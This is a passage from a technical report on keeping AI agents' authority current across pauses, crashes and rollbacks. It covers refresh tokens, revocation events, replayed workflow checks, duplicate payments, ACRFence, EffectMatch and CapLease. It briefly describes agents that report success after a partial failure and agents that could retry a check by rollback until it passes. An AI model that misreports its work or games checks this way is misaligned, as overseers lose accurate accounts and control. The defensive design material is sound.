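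This exchange can defeat the time limit. *Your OAuth Tokens Expire Mid-Task*, a practitioner's article from April 2026 on tianpan.co, describes a user who starts an agent at 9:00 and leaves the company at 9:30. At 9:45 the agent is still acting in that person's name because the refresh token still works. Every access token may have expired on time, but the software replaced each one automatically. T in the lease formula is then the time until the refresh token stops working, which could be weeks, rather than the life of the access token.

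A use limit fails in the same way if the server issues another 50 operations without checking the grant. The last step of the proof depends on the authority refusing a renewal, so the proof does not hold if renewals are automatic.

The article's remedy is to check at every refresh whether the user still has the authority the agent is using. If not, the server refuses the refresh, the task pauses, and a person decides whether to confirm or cancel it. For A, the server has to look up the grant itself, not just the manager's employment, since the manager may still work there after withdrawing the grant. Even then, a new token doesn't renew an approval the manager gave under an earlier epoch.

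OAuth servers don't always report how long a user's authorisation lasts. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) proposes that the server's reply give separate expiry times for the refresh token and the user's authorisation. An agent could use the authorisation's expiry time to avoid starting a task it won't be permitted to finish. The proposal is still a draft, and an expiry time wouldn't show whether someone had withdrawn the authorisation early.

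### When several workers share a refresh token

Some servers replace the refresh token each time a program uses it. This practice, called rotation, helps detect theft. If a thief and the legitimate program both hold a copy, whichever uses it second will present a token the server has already replaced. The server can't determine which of them is the thief, so it also revokes the current token, and the person has to log in again.

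An agent that resumes as several workers can trigger this by accident:

1. Workers 1 and 2 load the same saved state, which contains refresh token R1 and an expired access token.
2. Worker 1 sends R1 and receives R2. The server marks R1 as used.
3. Worker 2 sends R1. The server treats this as a sign of theft and revokes R2.
4. Neither worker can get another access token.

With rotation, as with fencing, the server refuses an older value once a newer one exists. A fencing check stops only the late worker, but rotation also stops the worker holding the newer value. No unauthorised call gets through, but the work stops, and there may be nobody available to log in.

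According to tianpan.co, the usual signs are a burst of reused-token errors when a workflow splits into parallel calls, followed by messages asking users to sign in again. The article's fix is a lock around the refresh. After getting the lock, a worker first rereads the stored token and uses the new one if another worker has already replaced it. Without this step, workers would still reuse the old token, but one at a time.

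For workers on different machines, the article suggests a lock that expires after a short time. This brings back the problem Kleppmann described, in which a worker stalls while holding the lock, wakes after it has expired, and sends a token that another worker has already replaced. A single worker can also end up with an old token if it crashes after the server issues R2 but before saving it. Having one credential service exchange the refresh token, and keeping the token out of the workers' saved state, prevents most of these cases, but the server's reply can still be lost.

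The standards leave some choice here. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700, January 2025), by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, covers token rotation and the detection of reused tokens. Django OAuth Toolkit's *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice* explains that this widely available library rotates tokens by default, but developers must switch on the setting that revokes every related token after a reuse. The same accidental reuse could therefore shut down the whole task on one server and only one worker on another.

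The planned successor, OAuth 2.1, is still a draft. Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) issued the sixteenth version, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, on 3 September. Its rotation rule appears to be narrower than the default that the tianpan.co article describes. As the identity company WorkOS summarises it, the rule requires public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret, either to rotate their refresh tokens or to tie each one to its sender. A thief can't use a token tied to a cryptographic key without also having the key. Such a token doesn't have to change at every use, so workers that share the key can avoid the race.

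### Telling the receiving service

In the methods described so far, the agent learns that its permission has ended from a message, a check or a refused renewal. The authority can instead notify the service that receives the agent's calls. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, has two specifications for this, both approved as final on 2 September 2025, according to its *Shared Signals Working Group* page.

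*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how the messages travel. A transmitter sends signed events to a receiver over a stream that the receiver has set up. The transmitter can push each event as it occurs, or the receiver can poll for new ones. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines what the events mean. It has separate event types for the end of a session, a change to a credential, and a change to a value in a token, such as the holder's role. The profile covers "human or robotic users", so an agent can be the subject of an event.

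In the profile's examples, the transmitter is an identity provider, the system where users log in, and the receiver is a service that those users reach through it. SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes a working transmitter that watches for changes to a person's identity record and sends session-revoked events when certain conditions are met. For the purchasing agents, the company's identity system would transmit and its payment service would receive:

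1. On Saturday the manager withdraws A's grant, and the identity system creates a session-revoked event that names A's session.
2. The identity system sends the event to the payment service.
3. The payment service verifies the signature and marks the session as ended.
4. On Monday A resumes with its old token and sends an order. The payment service refuses it.

The first three steps don't involve A, so they can run while it is paused. The pause even helps, because it gives the event until Monday to arrive. If the agent is active, the v × d bound still applies, but d now includes any time the event spends in a queue or waiting for the next poll. Each event can include the time of the revocation, which a payment service could use to find orders it accepted between then and the event's arrival.

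The protection depends on the receiver more than the diagram suggests. The framework doesn't require a shop to set up a stream, and whether the receiver must act on an event or can treat it as information only depends on the deployment. A payment service that records a session-revoked event but keeps accepting the old token may still follow the specification.

Events can also go missing. In the OpenID Foundation's *Make event queueing explicit* (2025), a contributor distinguishes between something happening, the transmitter queueing an event, and the event reaching the receiver. Pausing a stream stops only the last step. The transmitter should keep the queued events and send them later, but the framework allows it to drop some. If the stream is disabled, the transmitter keeps none. It may pause or disable a stream when the receiver has been inactive for too long, though it must announce this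 first. Because a receiver can't tell a broken stream from a period with no events, it can request a test event to check the connection. After any interruption, the payment service would be wise to look up the current grants rather than assume that nothing changed.

Under another rule, a transmitter that has held several events about the same subject may skip those that later events have cancelled or made out of date. This brings back the problem of a value that changes and then returns. If the cap is a value in A's token and the manager lowers and then restores it, the payment service may receive only the second event and detect no change, unless the event also contains the grant's epoch.

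None of these events would report B's $400 purchase, so the payment service still has to read the balance from the ledger.

How well different companies' products will work together is still uncertain. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) lists what each side must support and requires a product to handle at least one of three cases, one of which is session revocation. A product that supports only another case, such as changes in a device's security status, could comply without handling session-revoked events. The profile is a draft whose public review began in July 2026, but the working group decided on 15 September to revise the text and start again, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

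### How long each permission should last

Because events can be late or lost, the agent's credentials still need to expire. A single lifetime for all of them is a poor fit, since an hour of reading a catalogue is less dangerous than an hour of placing orders. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose that the longest lease should shrink as the permission becomes more powerful:

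longest lease = L / w(x)

Here x is a type of operation on a particular resource, w(x) is a weight for its power, and L is a constant that the organisation chooses. The example weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. With L = 60 minutes, an agent may hold a read permission for 60 minutes and a write permission for 20. The formula would give administration less than seven minutes. Weight multiplied by minutes is 60 in each case, so no single lease can expose more than 60 units.

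The agent begins with a small set of permissions, its baseline, and borrows anything further from an issuer. Borrowed authority returns to the baseline in three ways:

- The lease expires, and the issuer withdraws the permission.
- The agent's planner, the part that chooses its actions, gives the permission back early.
- The agent runs out of a separate budget, and the issuer withdraws everything it has borrowed.

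This budget is measured in points and is separate from the $1,000. Holding borrowed permission uses up points every minute, and they build up again over time. More powerful permissions use more points, as do repeated requests. In one example, an agent repairing a failed software build borrows permission to read the code, borrows write permission six minutes later, and returns both after another six minutes. This uses 93 points. Borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240 points and left the agent able to write for more than three times as long.

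Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the idea, and their short simulation is not evidence that it works. Nobody yet knows whether planners will return permissions in order to save points. Expiry and the budget don't depend on the planner's cooperation because the issuer enforces them, but it can do so only if it controls every route by which the agent can act. A forgotten password inside one of the agent's tools would still work after the lease ended.

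Short leases may also be impossible with existing tokens. The software-hosting site GitHub issues tokens to its apps that last an hour. The agent could keep using its token after a 20-minute lease ends unless the issuer can revoke the token online or route every call through its own proxy. Even then, revocation takes time, and requests already sent will finish.

The formula doesn't limit the number of uses, so an agent making 100 calls a second could make 120,000 in 20 minutes. For permission to place orders, the company would do better to combine the 20-minute limit with a small limit on uses, perhaps only one.

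### Short leases and unfinished work

Shorter leases require more renewals, mainly for agents that keep working. A weekend pause adds only one renewal on Monday, whether the lease lasted 20 minutes or eight hours. An agent that writes continuously for three hours needs nine 20-minute leases. If a person has to approve each one, they are interrupted eight times after the first approval.

People may not examine the eighth request closely. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company that reported a 93% approval rate for its coding agent's permission prompts. That figure suggests that many prompts added little, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. The company in the example can avoid most prompts by separating renewal from approval. The server renews the lease automatically while the grant and its epoch are unchanged, and asks the manager only when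 either has changed or the agent requests more than the grant allows.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest two further ways to reduce prompts. The issuer can combine related requests. In one example, the owner sees a single unusual request for 22 private code repositories instead of 22 separate ones. The issuer can also propose adding a permission to the baseline if an agent borrows it in task after task. That saves time, but it turns a lease into standing permission, which a paused agent keeps until somebody removes it. Standing permission seems reasonable for searching a catalogue but a bad idea for placing orders.

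Renewing access tokens early prevents some interruptions. The tianpan.co article advises replacing a token after 70 to 80% of its lifetime, and refreshing once more if a service unexpectedly rejects it. The task should stop after a second rejection, because repeated attempts can hide a real loss of permission.

Stopping an agent mid-task needs care. In the article's opening example, an agent's token expires at step 27 of 40. Some agents respond to such a failure by trying a different tool, and others report success because some steps worked. A new token lets the agent continue but doesn't show whether the agent's last order went through.

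## Resuming and rolling back saved workflows: Temporal, LangGraph and ACRFence

How a resumed agent handles an unfinished order depends partly on how its software rebuilds the interrupted task. Some workflow engines replay recorded results, so a permission check made before the pause returns the same answer. Others rerun part of the program, which can refresh that answer but can also repeat a purchase.

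### Replaying recorded results

Temporal, an engine for long-running programs, divides a program into a workflow and activities. The workflow determines what happens and in what order. Activities do everything that involves the outside world, such as calling another company's service, querying a database or sending a request to a language model. When an activity finishes, Temporal stores its result in the event history, an ordered log of everything that has happened in the workflow.

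According to Temporal's current documentation, the engine does not normally resume a workflow from a copy of the computer's memory. It runs the workflow's code again from the start and uses the event history to bring it back to the point it had reached. For agent A, this could go as follows:

1. On Friday the workflow calls an activity that checks whether A may spend $600. The activity returns "authorised", and the engine stores that answer.
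2. The workflow sets a timer for Monday morning, when the supplier opens.
3. Over the weekend B spends $400, the manager lowers the cap, and the machine running the workflow restarts.
4. On Monday another machine runs the workflow's code from the start. When the code reaches the permission check, the engine supplies Friday's answer without running the activity again.
5. The workflow continues past the timer and places the order.

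This is the right behaviour for most activities. If the activity had placed an order on Friday, running it again would buy the goods twice. Mistral AI's *Events* describes the same rule for the company's workflows. The problem is that the engine treats a permission check like any other completed activity.

Even if the first machine had run all weekend, the workflow would still have kept "authorised" in a variable and placed the same order on Monday. Replay restores the program to the state it would have had without the restart, including any outdated answers.

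The same applies to the clock. Temporal explains that workflow code takes the time from the engine so that it matches the recorded history. If the code checked on Friday that the grant had not expired, that check will pass again during Monday's replay, even if the grant expired on Sunday. The workflow needs to check the end date again after the timer.

### Running an interrupted step again

LangGraph, a toolkit from the company LangChain, represents an agent's work as a graph of steps called nodes and saves the agent's state between steps. To get a person's answer, a node's code calls a function named "interrupt", which pauses the run. According to LangChain's current documentation, the node restarts from its beginning when the run resumes, so any code before the interrupt runs again. The interrupt call then returns the person's answer.

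Suppose a single node checks A's budget, pays the supplier a $50 deposit and then asks the manager to confirm the full order. When the manager answers on Monday, the node checks the budget again and gets a current result, but it also pays a second deposit.

LangGraph keeps the results of nodes that finished before the interrupted one, so it doesn't refresh every check this way. If the budget check was in an earlier node, A resumes with Friday's result, as it would with Temporal.

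In the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer describes nodes whose early code must run only once so that a person can verify the work. The team considered splitting each node in two, with the early work in the first and the interrupt in the second. They also found an internal flag that shows when a node is resuming, but it turns on during ordinary retries too, so they thought it was a bad choice for a product.

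Splitting the node would prevent the second deposit. But if the budget check moves into the first node along with the deposit, LangGraph will save the check's result and A will no longer get a fresh one. The developer therefore has to put the deposit in a node that finishes before the pause, and the check for the full order after the pause.

### Checking in the step that acts

Where exactly the later check should go is the subject of a thread on Temporal's forum, *Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows*. A developer asked how to make sure that permission still holds when a workflow resumes after waiting minutes or hours for a person. One contributor replied that a separate check after the pause only moves the gap between checking and acting. The contributor recommended a single activity that does three things:

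1. It checks the current permission.
2. It obtains a short-lived credential that is valid only for this action.
3. It performs the action and sends the receiving service the terms of the original decision, such as the resource, the action and a short fingerprint of the plan. The receiving service refuses if those terms no longer hold.

If the check is a separate activity, the engine stores "authorised" as soon as the check finishes. If the ordering activity then fails and the engine retries it an hour later, the workflow still relies on the stored answer. When both are in one activity, each new attempt includes a new check. The contributor gives a similar warning about Temporal's "sideEffect" function, which saves a value such as a random number for later replays. A permission check inside that function would stay "authorised" in every replay.

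The developer who asked the question was satisfied that this made check and use atomic in the way that matters, which seems slightly too generous. The activity can still stall after step 1, like Kleppmann's lease holder, and send its order late. The condition in step 3 catches a late order because the payment service compares A's epoch with the current one as it makes the payment. If the receiving service doesn't check conditions, the credential's short life limits the gap between check and use but doesn't close it.

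The developer also warned against fingerprinting the whole system's state, because any irrelevant change would then block the action. Each activity should instead declare what it depends on. For A's order, this would include the grant's epoch, the supplier and the amount, but not the wording of the catalogue. If the list includes the supplier but omits the supplier's bank account, a change of account will go unnoticed.

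When the check fails, the activity should return an error marked as not retryable. Without that mark, the engine may keep resending an order that the manager has forbidden. After the error, the workflow can stop or compensate for what it has already done. Stopping doesn't reverse earlier actions, so the developer of each activity has to decide how to cancel or correct it.

All of this is practitioners' advice, and nobody in the thread reports testing it. Nobody there answers the last question, whether issuing a credential for every action becomes a bottleneck.

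### Why an agent's retry may look like a new request

A rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint earlier than its latest saved state, and the agent may lose its record of everything it did after that checkpoint. It may then repeat an action that external systems have already recorded. An idempotency key prevents this only if the repeated request carries the same key.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number, and the bank carries out the transfer. The agent then crashes while trying to confirm the receipt, and its software returns it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new reference number. The bank has no earlier transfer under that number, so it sends another $500. Both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records.

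A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing the next word or fragment. Its operators can set it to choose the most probable one every time, but small rounding differences in the processors' arithmetic can still change the choice. One early difference can change the rest of the text. The restored agent may therefore write a new reference number, describe the purchase differently or choose another tool.

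An ordinary program would also create a new random number if it rolled back to a point before it created the first. A's software can fix this fairly simply by creating the key when the manager approves the order, storing it outside the checkpoint and attaching it to every attempt, whatever the model writes. The case Zhou and Zhang raised, in which the agent splits the order, is harder because neither half matches the original request.

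Temporal treats a request to a language model as an activity. If it recorded the model's reply before a crash, replay gives the restarted workflow the same reply, from which it can build the same order. This protection ends when a developer rolls the agent back and asks the model again.

### What Zheng and colleagues found

To find out how common such problems are, Zheng and colleagues searched for reports about 12 agent frameworks and coding assistants. They found at least one relevant issue for each, and at least 45 in total. LangGraph had eight or more, OpenClaw six, and CrewAI and Claude Code five each. Users described tools running twice after a resume, emails going out again and cards being charged repeatedly.

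The counts don't show which products are least safe, because a popular product attracts more reports. Some of the issues also have little to do with checkpoints, such as the three for n8n, which concern charges repeated by ordinary retries. The survey does show that developers met these problems independently in many products. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

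The researchers then tested an agent running Qwen3-32B in Claude Code with a simulated bank that detected duplicates by reference number. The bank made a duplicate transfer in all 10 trials in which the agent was restored to a checkpoint, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore.

The comparison shows that restoring the agent caused the duplicates, rather than a general tendency to pay twice. It is weaker evidence of how often models change a request in other ways, since a new reference number was enough to get past this bank's check. Ten trials with one model also don't support the paper's claim that agents "inevitably" produce different calls after a restore. The researchers did not test the simple remedy of keeping the reference number outside the model.

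A second experiment tested single-use approvals. The agent obtained an approval token, used it, and returned to a checkpoint where the token still appeared unused. A service that checked only the token's signature accepted it again in both trials, while a service that kept a record of used tokens refused it. Two trials are very few, but the result follows from the design, because using a token doesn't invalidate its signature.

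The record that a token or approval has been used must also survive the rollback. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a system for storing passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after somebody restored the database from a snapshot taken before the token was used. A company that restores its ledger from Friday's backup would likewise lose the record of every approval its agents used at the weekend.

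### Replay or fork

ACRFence is the safeguard that Zheng and colleagues propose. It would sit between the agent and its tools and keep a log of every action that the agent can't undo. Each entry would include the tool, the details of the call and the branch of work it belonged to. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally vary between attempts, such as reference numbers and times, and look at those that express what the agent means to do, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible outcomes:

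- If the new call means the same as the logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded response and doesn't carry out the action again. This is a replay.
- If the call differs in substance, ACRFence blocks it and shows what happened earlier. The call can proceed only as an explicit fork, with a new branch number.
- If the call would reuse an approval that has already served its purpose, ACRFence tells the agent before it tries.

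Suppose A orders an $80 chair, crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before the order. If A orders the same chair with a new reference number, it receives the first order's confirmation. If it chooses an $80 desk instead, ACRFence stops A and shows it the earlier chair order. A or its operator can then decide whether the company wants both.

The rule has an advantage over strict replay because people often roll an agent back so that it will try something else. But the software can't always tell a retry from a new purchase by content alone. If the company needs a second identical chair, the software might return the old confirmation and never order it. A fork also doesn't renew permission. The new branch number records that the desk is a separate purchase, but somebody still has to check the desk against the manager's lower cap.

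Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they published the paper. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call and that somebody could deliberately mislead it, and they have no figures for its accuracy or cost. For payments, a fixed rule that compares the amount, recipient and approval number may be a safer start than a second language model.

### Five ways a rollback can fail

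Repeated actions are only one kind of rollback failure. *Safe to Resume?* sorts rollback failures into five classes and measures them on five systems. LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's conversation, results and progress. Hermes and Cline save project files. E2B saves the agent's whole sandbox (the closed environment it works in), including running programs.

The researchers ran 347 tasks on each system, 1,735 executions in all, with DeepSeek-v4 as the model. For each execution, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for the five failures. One execution could show several of them.

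| Failure | Example | Executions |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent remembers validating a file, but a restart rebuilds the file from its original template | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Saved parts come from different moments | The agent remembers that the tests passed, but its files are from before the repair | 489 (28.2%) |
| The outside world has changed | The agent continues a task under a policy that has since changed | 198 (11.4%) |
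| The agent gets a different result the second time | A new random selection of tests misses the fault that the first selection found | 1,174 (67.7%) |
| The agent forgets a lasting effect | The agent creates a cloud credential, loses the record and creates another, while the first stays active | 40 (2.3%) |

For these figures, the researchers counted as a hazard any saved fact or result whose change could make a task fail or end differently. That is a broad test, so the 67.7% doesn't mean that two-thirds of rollbacks do harm.

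The 2.3% could also be too low for purchasing agents. Most of the tasks involved files, databases or simulated rooms, and few had lasting effects on outside services. Purchasing agents have such effects all the time, so forgotten purchases would probably be more common among them.

A larger checkpoint can prevent some of these failures. E2B had neither of the first two kinds of failure, because it saves the files and running programs together. Hermes and Cline accounted for all 489 cases in the second row, about 70% of their executions. Cline lets users restore the files without the task history, or the task history without the files. Hermes restores the chosen files but goes back only one turn in the conversation. E2B still had 55 cases in which the outside world had changed.

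Agent A's note belongs to the third class. The study found that saved states contained 1,357 references that depended on outside conditions, including "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). A note that reads "remaining $700" has the same fault. If A had saved "$700 left on Friday at 16:00, under epoch 7", the figure would be just as outdated on Monday, but A's software could detect that.

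The fourth class can affect approvals too. If a manager approves an order from one supplier and the agent then rolls back and chooses another, the old approval is still in its saved state. The approval therefore has to name the supplier and amount, and the payment service has to compare them with the order. Repeated rollbacks could also let an agent retry a check until it passes, which a durable record of the first result would prevent. The paper itself recommends saving clearer instructions, such as the order of the steps and the conditions for success, so that the resumed agent has fewer ways to diverge.

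### Recording an action before or after it happens

Whether an agent forgets an effect can depend on when it records the action. If A places an order and then records it, a crash in between leaves a real order with no record, and A may order again. If A records the order first, a crash in between leaves a record of an order that was never placed, and A may never place it.

*Safe to Resume?* tests both sequences on 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. The researchers crashed each workflow between the two steps, then resumed it from the latest checkpoint. Acting first went wrong in 90 cases, and recording first in 93. These rates are high because every crash came at the worst moment, and such crashes would be much rarer in ordinary use. But the test shows that changing the order only replaces the risk of repeating an action with the risk of omitting it.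 Preventing both requires a mechanism outside the checkpoint, such as a shared transaction, an idempotency key or a durable record of effects.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that accepts some omissions and delays in order to avoid duplicates. EffectMatch compares the changes an action makes with the changes that somebody approved. Where it can, it holds the changes back until it has compared them and saves them only if they match. It then writes a final record of the outcome, and later steps may begin only if that record shows success.

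The researchers tested what happens when the process doing the work stops. They replayed tool calls from 18 public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. Each task ran five times in each of six scenarios, for a total of 540 processes. After each process ended, two new ones read the saved data and the final record to check whether the next step could begin, for a total of 1,080 continuation checks.

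| Scenario, 90 runs each | Correct result saved | Final record saved | Next step allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process finishes normally | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| It stops before saving the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It saves the result but stops before the final record | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| It stops after the final record | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| It omits the first change and stops before saving | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It omits the first change and stops after the final record | 35 | 90 | 35 |

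No later step began without a valid result, and the two new processes never released the same step twice. In the third row, all 90 results were correct, but the next step stayed blocked because nothing confirmed them. The new processes could read final records but not reconstruct missing ones. A company using this method would therefore need a person or another program to compare the business data with the approval and clear the backlog.

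In the last row, the software wrote a final record in all 90 runs, but only 35 of those records showed a success. In those 35 runs, the missing change did not affect the end result. The software rejected the other 55.

This is good evidence that the records control what happens after a restart. It doesn't show how a live agent would behave, because the calls were fixed in advance and the services were local simulations. The researchers' comparison also used results saved from earlier correct runs. A company won't have these for a new purchase, so it would have to state the approved result beforehand.

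EffectMatch also ties each approval to the current state of the task and to one execution. The software marks the approval as used before the action can have any effect. If A crashes right after that, the approval stays used even though the shop never received the order. Zhang and colleagues treat a later retry as a new action that needs new authority. The full system refused all 20 attempts to replay an approved action. With the one-use rule switched off, all 20 produced a duplicate effect.

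This will sometimes annoy the manager, who has to approve the same chair twice because of a crash, but for purchases that is usually better than paying twice. The extra approval would be hard to justify for an action that does no harm when repeated, such as saving the same file again.

### Stopping, waiting or asking again

When A's check fails on Monday, an error message alone doesn't tell it what to do next. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, propose rules for this as part of a testing method they call the Agentic Living Lab. Before an important action, the software marks every required condition as passed, failed or unknown. It then makes one of four decisions:

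- It denies the action if any condition has definitely failed.
- It escalates if no condition has failed, but the action needs a decision from someone with more authority and there is an approved way to ask.
- It holds the action if the only thing missing is evidence that may still arrive.
- It allows the action if every condition has passed. It must still reserve any shared money before acting.

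If several of these apply, denial takes priority over escalation, and escalation over holding. An agent whose grant has ended therefore can't keep its order pending by waiting for a missing receipt.

The researchers turned some of the rules into small test cases, each with an expected decision. Four of them fit agent A closely:

| Test case | Agent A on Monday | What A should do |
|---|---|---|
| C1: outdated grant | The manager withdrew the grant on Saturday | Stop. Place no order and reserve no money |
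| C2a: missing evidence | A required quotation from the supplier has not arrived | Wait, with a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes |
| C2b: new approval needed | The grant doesn't cover this order, but the manager may approve it | Ask. Keep the original order blocked in the meantime |
| C6: uncertain result | A sent an order before the crash and received no reply | Find out what happened. Don't report success or simply send it again |

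Another case, C8, has a person withdraw permission during the task, and the expected decision on any later action is again a denial.

Waiting creates a second pause, so permission can go stale again. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, the software rechecks every condition when the missing evidence arrives, rather than simply releasing the held action. If the manager withdraws the grant while A is waiting for the quotation, A must stop even though the quotation has arrived. An approval after an escalation changes what A may do, and A's order then goes through a new check. If B spends the remaining money at 11:59 and the manager approves A's order at noon, the order still can't proceed.

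When A tries to spend $600 with $100 left, it clearly fails the budget condition, but it isn't always obvious whether A should stop or ask a person. In the researchers' travel example, the software denies a flight change that exceeds the agent's spending limit. Yet C2b sends a request to a person when the current grant isn't sufficient. The company has to decide in advance which limits a manager may raise during a task and which are final. For A, a sensible rule would be to deny the saved $600 order and let A submit a new request that shows the current cap, B's spending and the remaining $100.

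An agent that escalates every doubtful case looks safe but leaves most of the work to people. Wang and colleagues suggest counting the escalations that the rules didn't require and measuring how long people spend on them. A could avoid many of these escalations by first looking up facts that need no human judgement, such as the current epoch and balance.

The test cases are constructed examples, and the paper has no results from real agents. A small program reproduces the expected decisions but doesn't send any actions, so it can't verify that a denied order stays unsent. The cases are more useful as a list of behaviour to test than as evidence that the rules work in practice.

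Stopping A prevents only actions it has not yet taken. If A placed an order on Friday and the manager withdrew the grant on Saturday, the company may still owe the supplier. Cancelling the order is another action with its own consequences, perhaps including a fee, and A needs current permission for that too.

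## CapLease: counting the uses of an approval

A company that wants one approval to lead to one payment will often issue a single-use token, which the receiving service accepts once and then refuses. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe how the company can still pay twice, even though every token works as intended:

1. A user confirms a transfer of $500, and the company's token issuer creates a single-use token, z₁.
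2. The agent presents z₁, and the bank transfers $500.
3. The bank's acknowledgement gets lost on its way back.
4. The agent can't tell whether the transfer happened, so it asks the issuer for permission to make it again.
5. The issuer's records show that z₁ is used up, but they contain nothing about the approval behind it. It issues a new token, z₂.
6. The bank has never seen z₂, so it transfers another $500.

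A list of used tokens would stop somebody from presenting z₁ again, but z₂ isn't on the list. Xu and colleagues use the term semantic replay for cases where one authorisation takes effect more often than it allows, although no token is reused. This can happen without an attacker, since an agent may ask again because it has made a new plan, handed the task to another agent or restarted after a crash. Their remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the approval instead of uses of the token.

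### What CapLease counts

The thing it counts is an authorisation instance:

α = (σ, e_u, b)

Here σ is the action's identity, which consists of the user it is for, the operation, all its details and the resource it affects. The confirmation event, e_u, is one particular decision by a user who has seen the action. The budget, b, is the number of times the agent may carry out the action. Suppose the manager approves an $80 chair at 16:00 on Friday. Then σ covers the company, the order, the chair, the price and the supplier, e_u is that decision, and b is 1.

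The formula doesn't include a token number or the agent. CapLease keeps the agent, its session, its task and the policy epoch in a separate list, which limits who may use the approval and under what conditions. When agent A restarts in a new session, σ and e_u stay the same, so the ledger finds the existing record and gives A no new budget.

Including the confirmation event also lets the ledger distinguish a retry from a second purchase of the same chair, which ACRFence could not always do. A retry refers to the manager's original decision. Buying another chair requires a new decision, and the ledger opens a second record for it. The approval software has to return the same e_u whenever it repeats a request for confirmation. Otherwise, a browser that resends one click could create two approvals.

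CapLease can't prevent a duplicate purchase when the manager approves it twice. If A asks again on Monday and the manager, thinking Friday's order failed, confirms again, the ledger will allow the purchase of a second chair. The approval screen should therefore show that an earlier approval exists and whether anyone knows its outcome.

For each authorisation instance, CapLease aims to keep three numbers at or below b:

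- **Issue:** the number of uses the ledger makes available. This bound rules out z₂.
- **Admission:** the number of uses that agents begin. This stops two workers from both starting on the last remaining use.
- **Effect:** the number of times the action actually happens.

The company can enforce the first two with its own database, but the third also depends on the receiving service.

### Issued, Prepared and Committed

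The ledger divides the budget into b slots, each good for one use, and every slot moves through three states:

1. **Issued.** A separate check, the authority gate, first decides whether the action fits the user's task and the company's policy. CapLease then verifies that the confirmation covers this action and this budget, and looks for a record with the same σ and e_u. If there is one, it returns that record. If not, it creates one. The verification and the search or creation form a single transaction.
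2. **Prepared.** Before acting, A's software checks that the approval is in date, belongs to A, matches the action and has the current epochs. The ledger then changes the slot from Issued to Prepared, provided that it is still Issued and nobody has revoked it. The comparison and the change are one indivisible step, so if two workers try at once, only one succeeds.
3. **Committed.** A's software sends the order with an idempotency key. The shop returns a receipt containing the same key, and the ledger checks it before marking the slot as Committed.

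CapLease calculates the key as:

k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)

H is a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same short value. Its input here is the record's permanent number ν, the slot's number j and the name of the tool, joined together. The language model chooses none of these, so A's software can still produce Friday's key on Monday, whatever the model writes.

The middle state, Prepared, is needed because the company's ledger and the shop usually can't share a transaction. As in the tests in *Safe to Resume?*, A can crash between placing an order and recording it. Prepared means only that an attempt may have begun. If A restarts after a crash and finds the slot Issued, it has sent nothing and can start normally. If the slot is Committed, the order is complete. If it is Prepared, the outcome is unknown, so A's software sends the same order again with the same key. A shop that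 already has the order returns the first result.

Unlike EffectMatch, CapLease lets A finish the old action without new authority. This spares the manager a second request, but CapLease relies much more on how the shop handles the key.

When A passes the task to another agent, CapLease creates a child context under the same authorisation instance. The child can have a smaller budget, a narrower scope or an earlier end date, but it can't change the action or the confirmation. Creating the child uses or reserves part of the parent's budget. If A holds an approval for five identical chairs and gives another agent two, A can order only three and the other agent only two. A can't use the other agent's two even if that agent pauses, so the company also needs a rule for returning unused budget.

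### What the receiving service does with the key

Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, set out how a web service should treat these keys:

| Request | What the service should do |
|---|---|
| New key | Carry out the request |
| Known key, first request finished | Give a response consistent with the first result |
| Known key, first request still running | Report a conflict |
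| Known key, different details | Refuse |
| No key where the service requires one | Refuse |

A service can detect changed details in a repeated request by storing a fingerprint of the first one. The document is still a draft, and a client can't assume that an unfamiliar service will support its key. Services that do accept keys may use different names for them. PayPal, for example, uses its own request header, while Square recommends a field in the request body. CapLease therefore needs the rules for each service it calls.

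Services also delete keys after a time, which is a serious problem for an agent that pauses. According to its *Idempotent requests*, Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and it then treats a request with that key as new. The payment company Checkout.com also keeps keys for 24 hours by default (*Idempotency*, 2025), and Chargebee keeps them for only 30 minutes (*Idempotent requests*). If A's payment went through on Friday and A repeats it on Monday with the same key, the service may charge the company again. The guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove assumes that the service recognises the key, so a paused agent is covered only if the service keeps the key for as long as the agent might pause.

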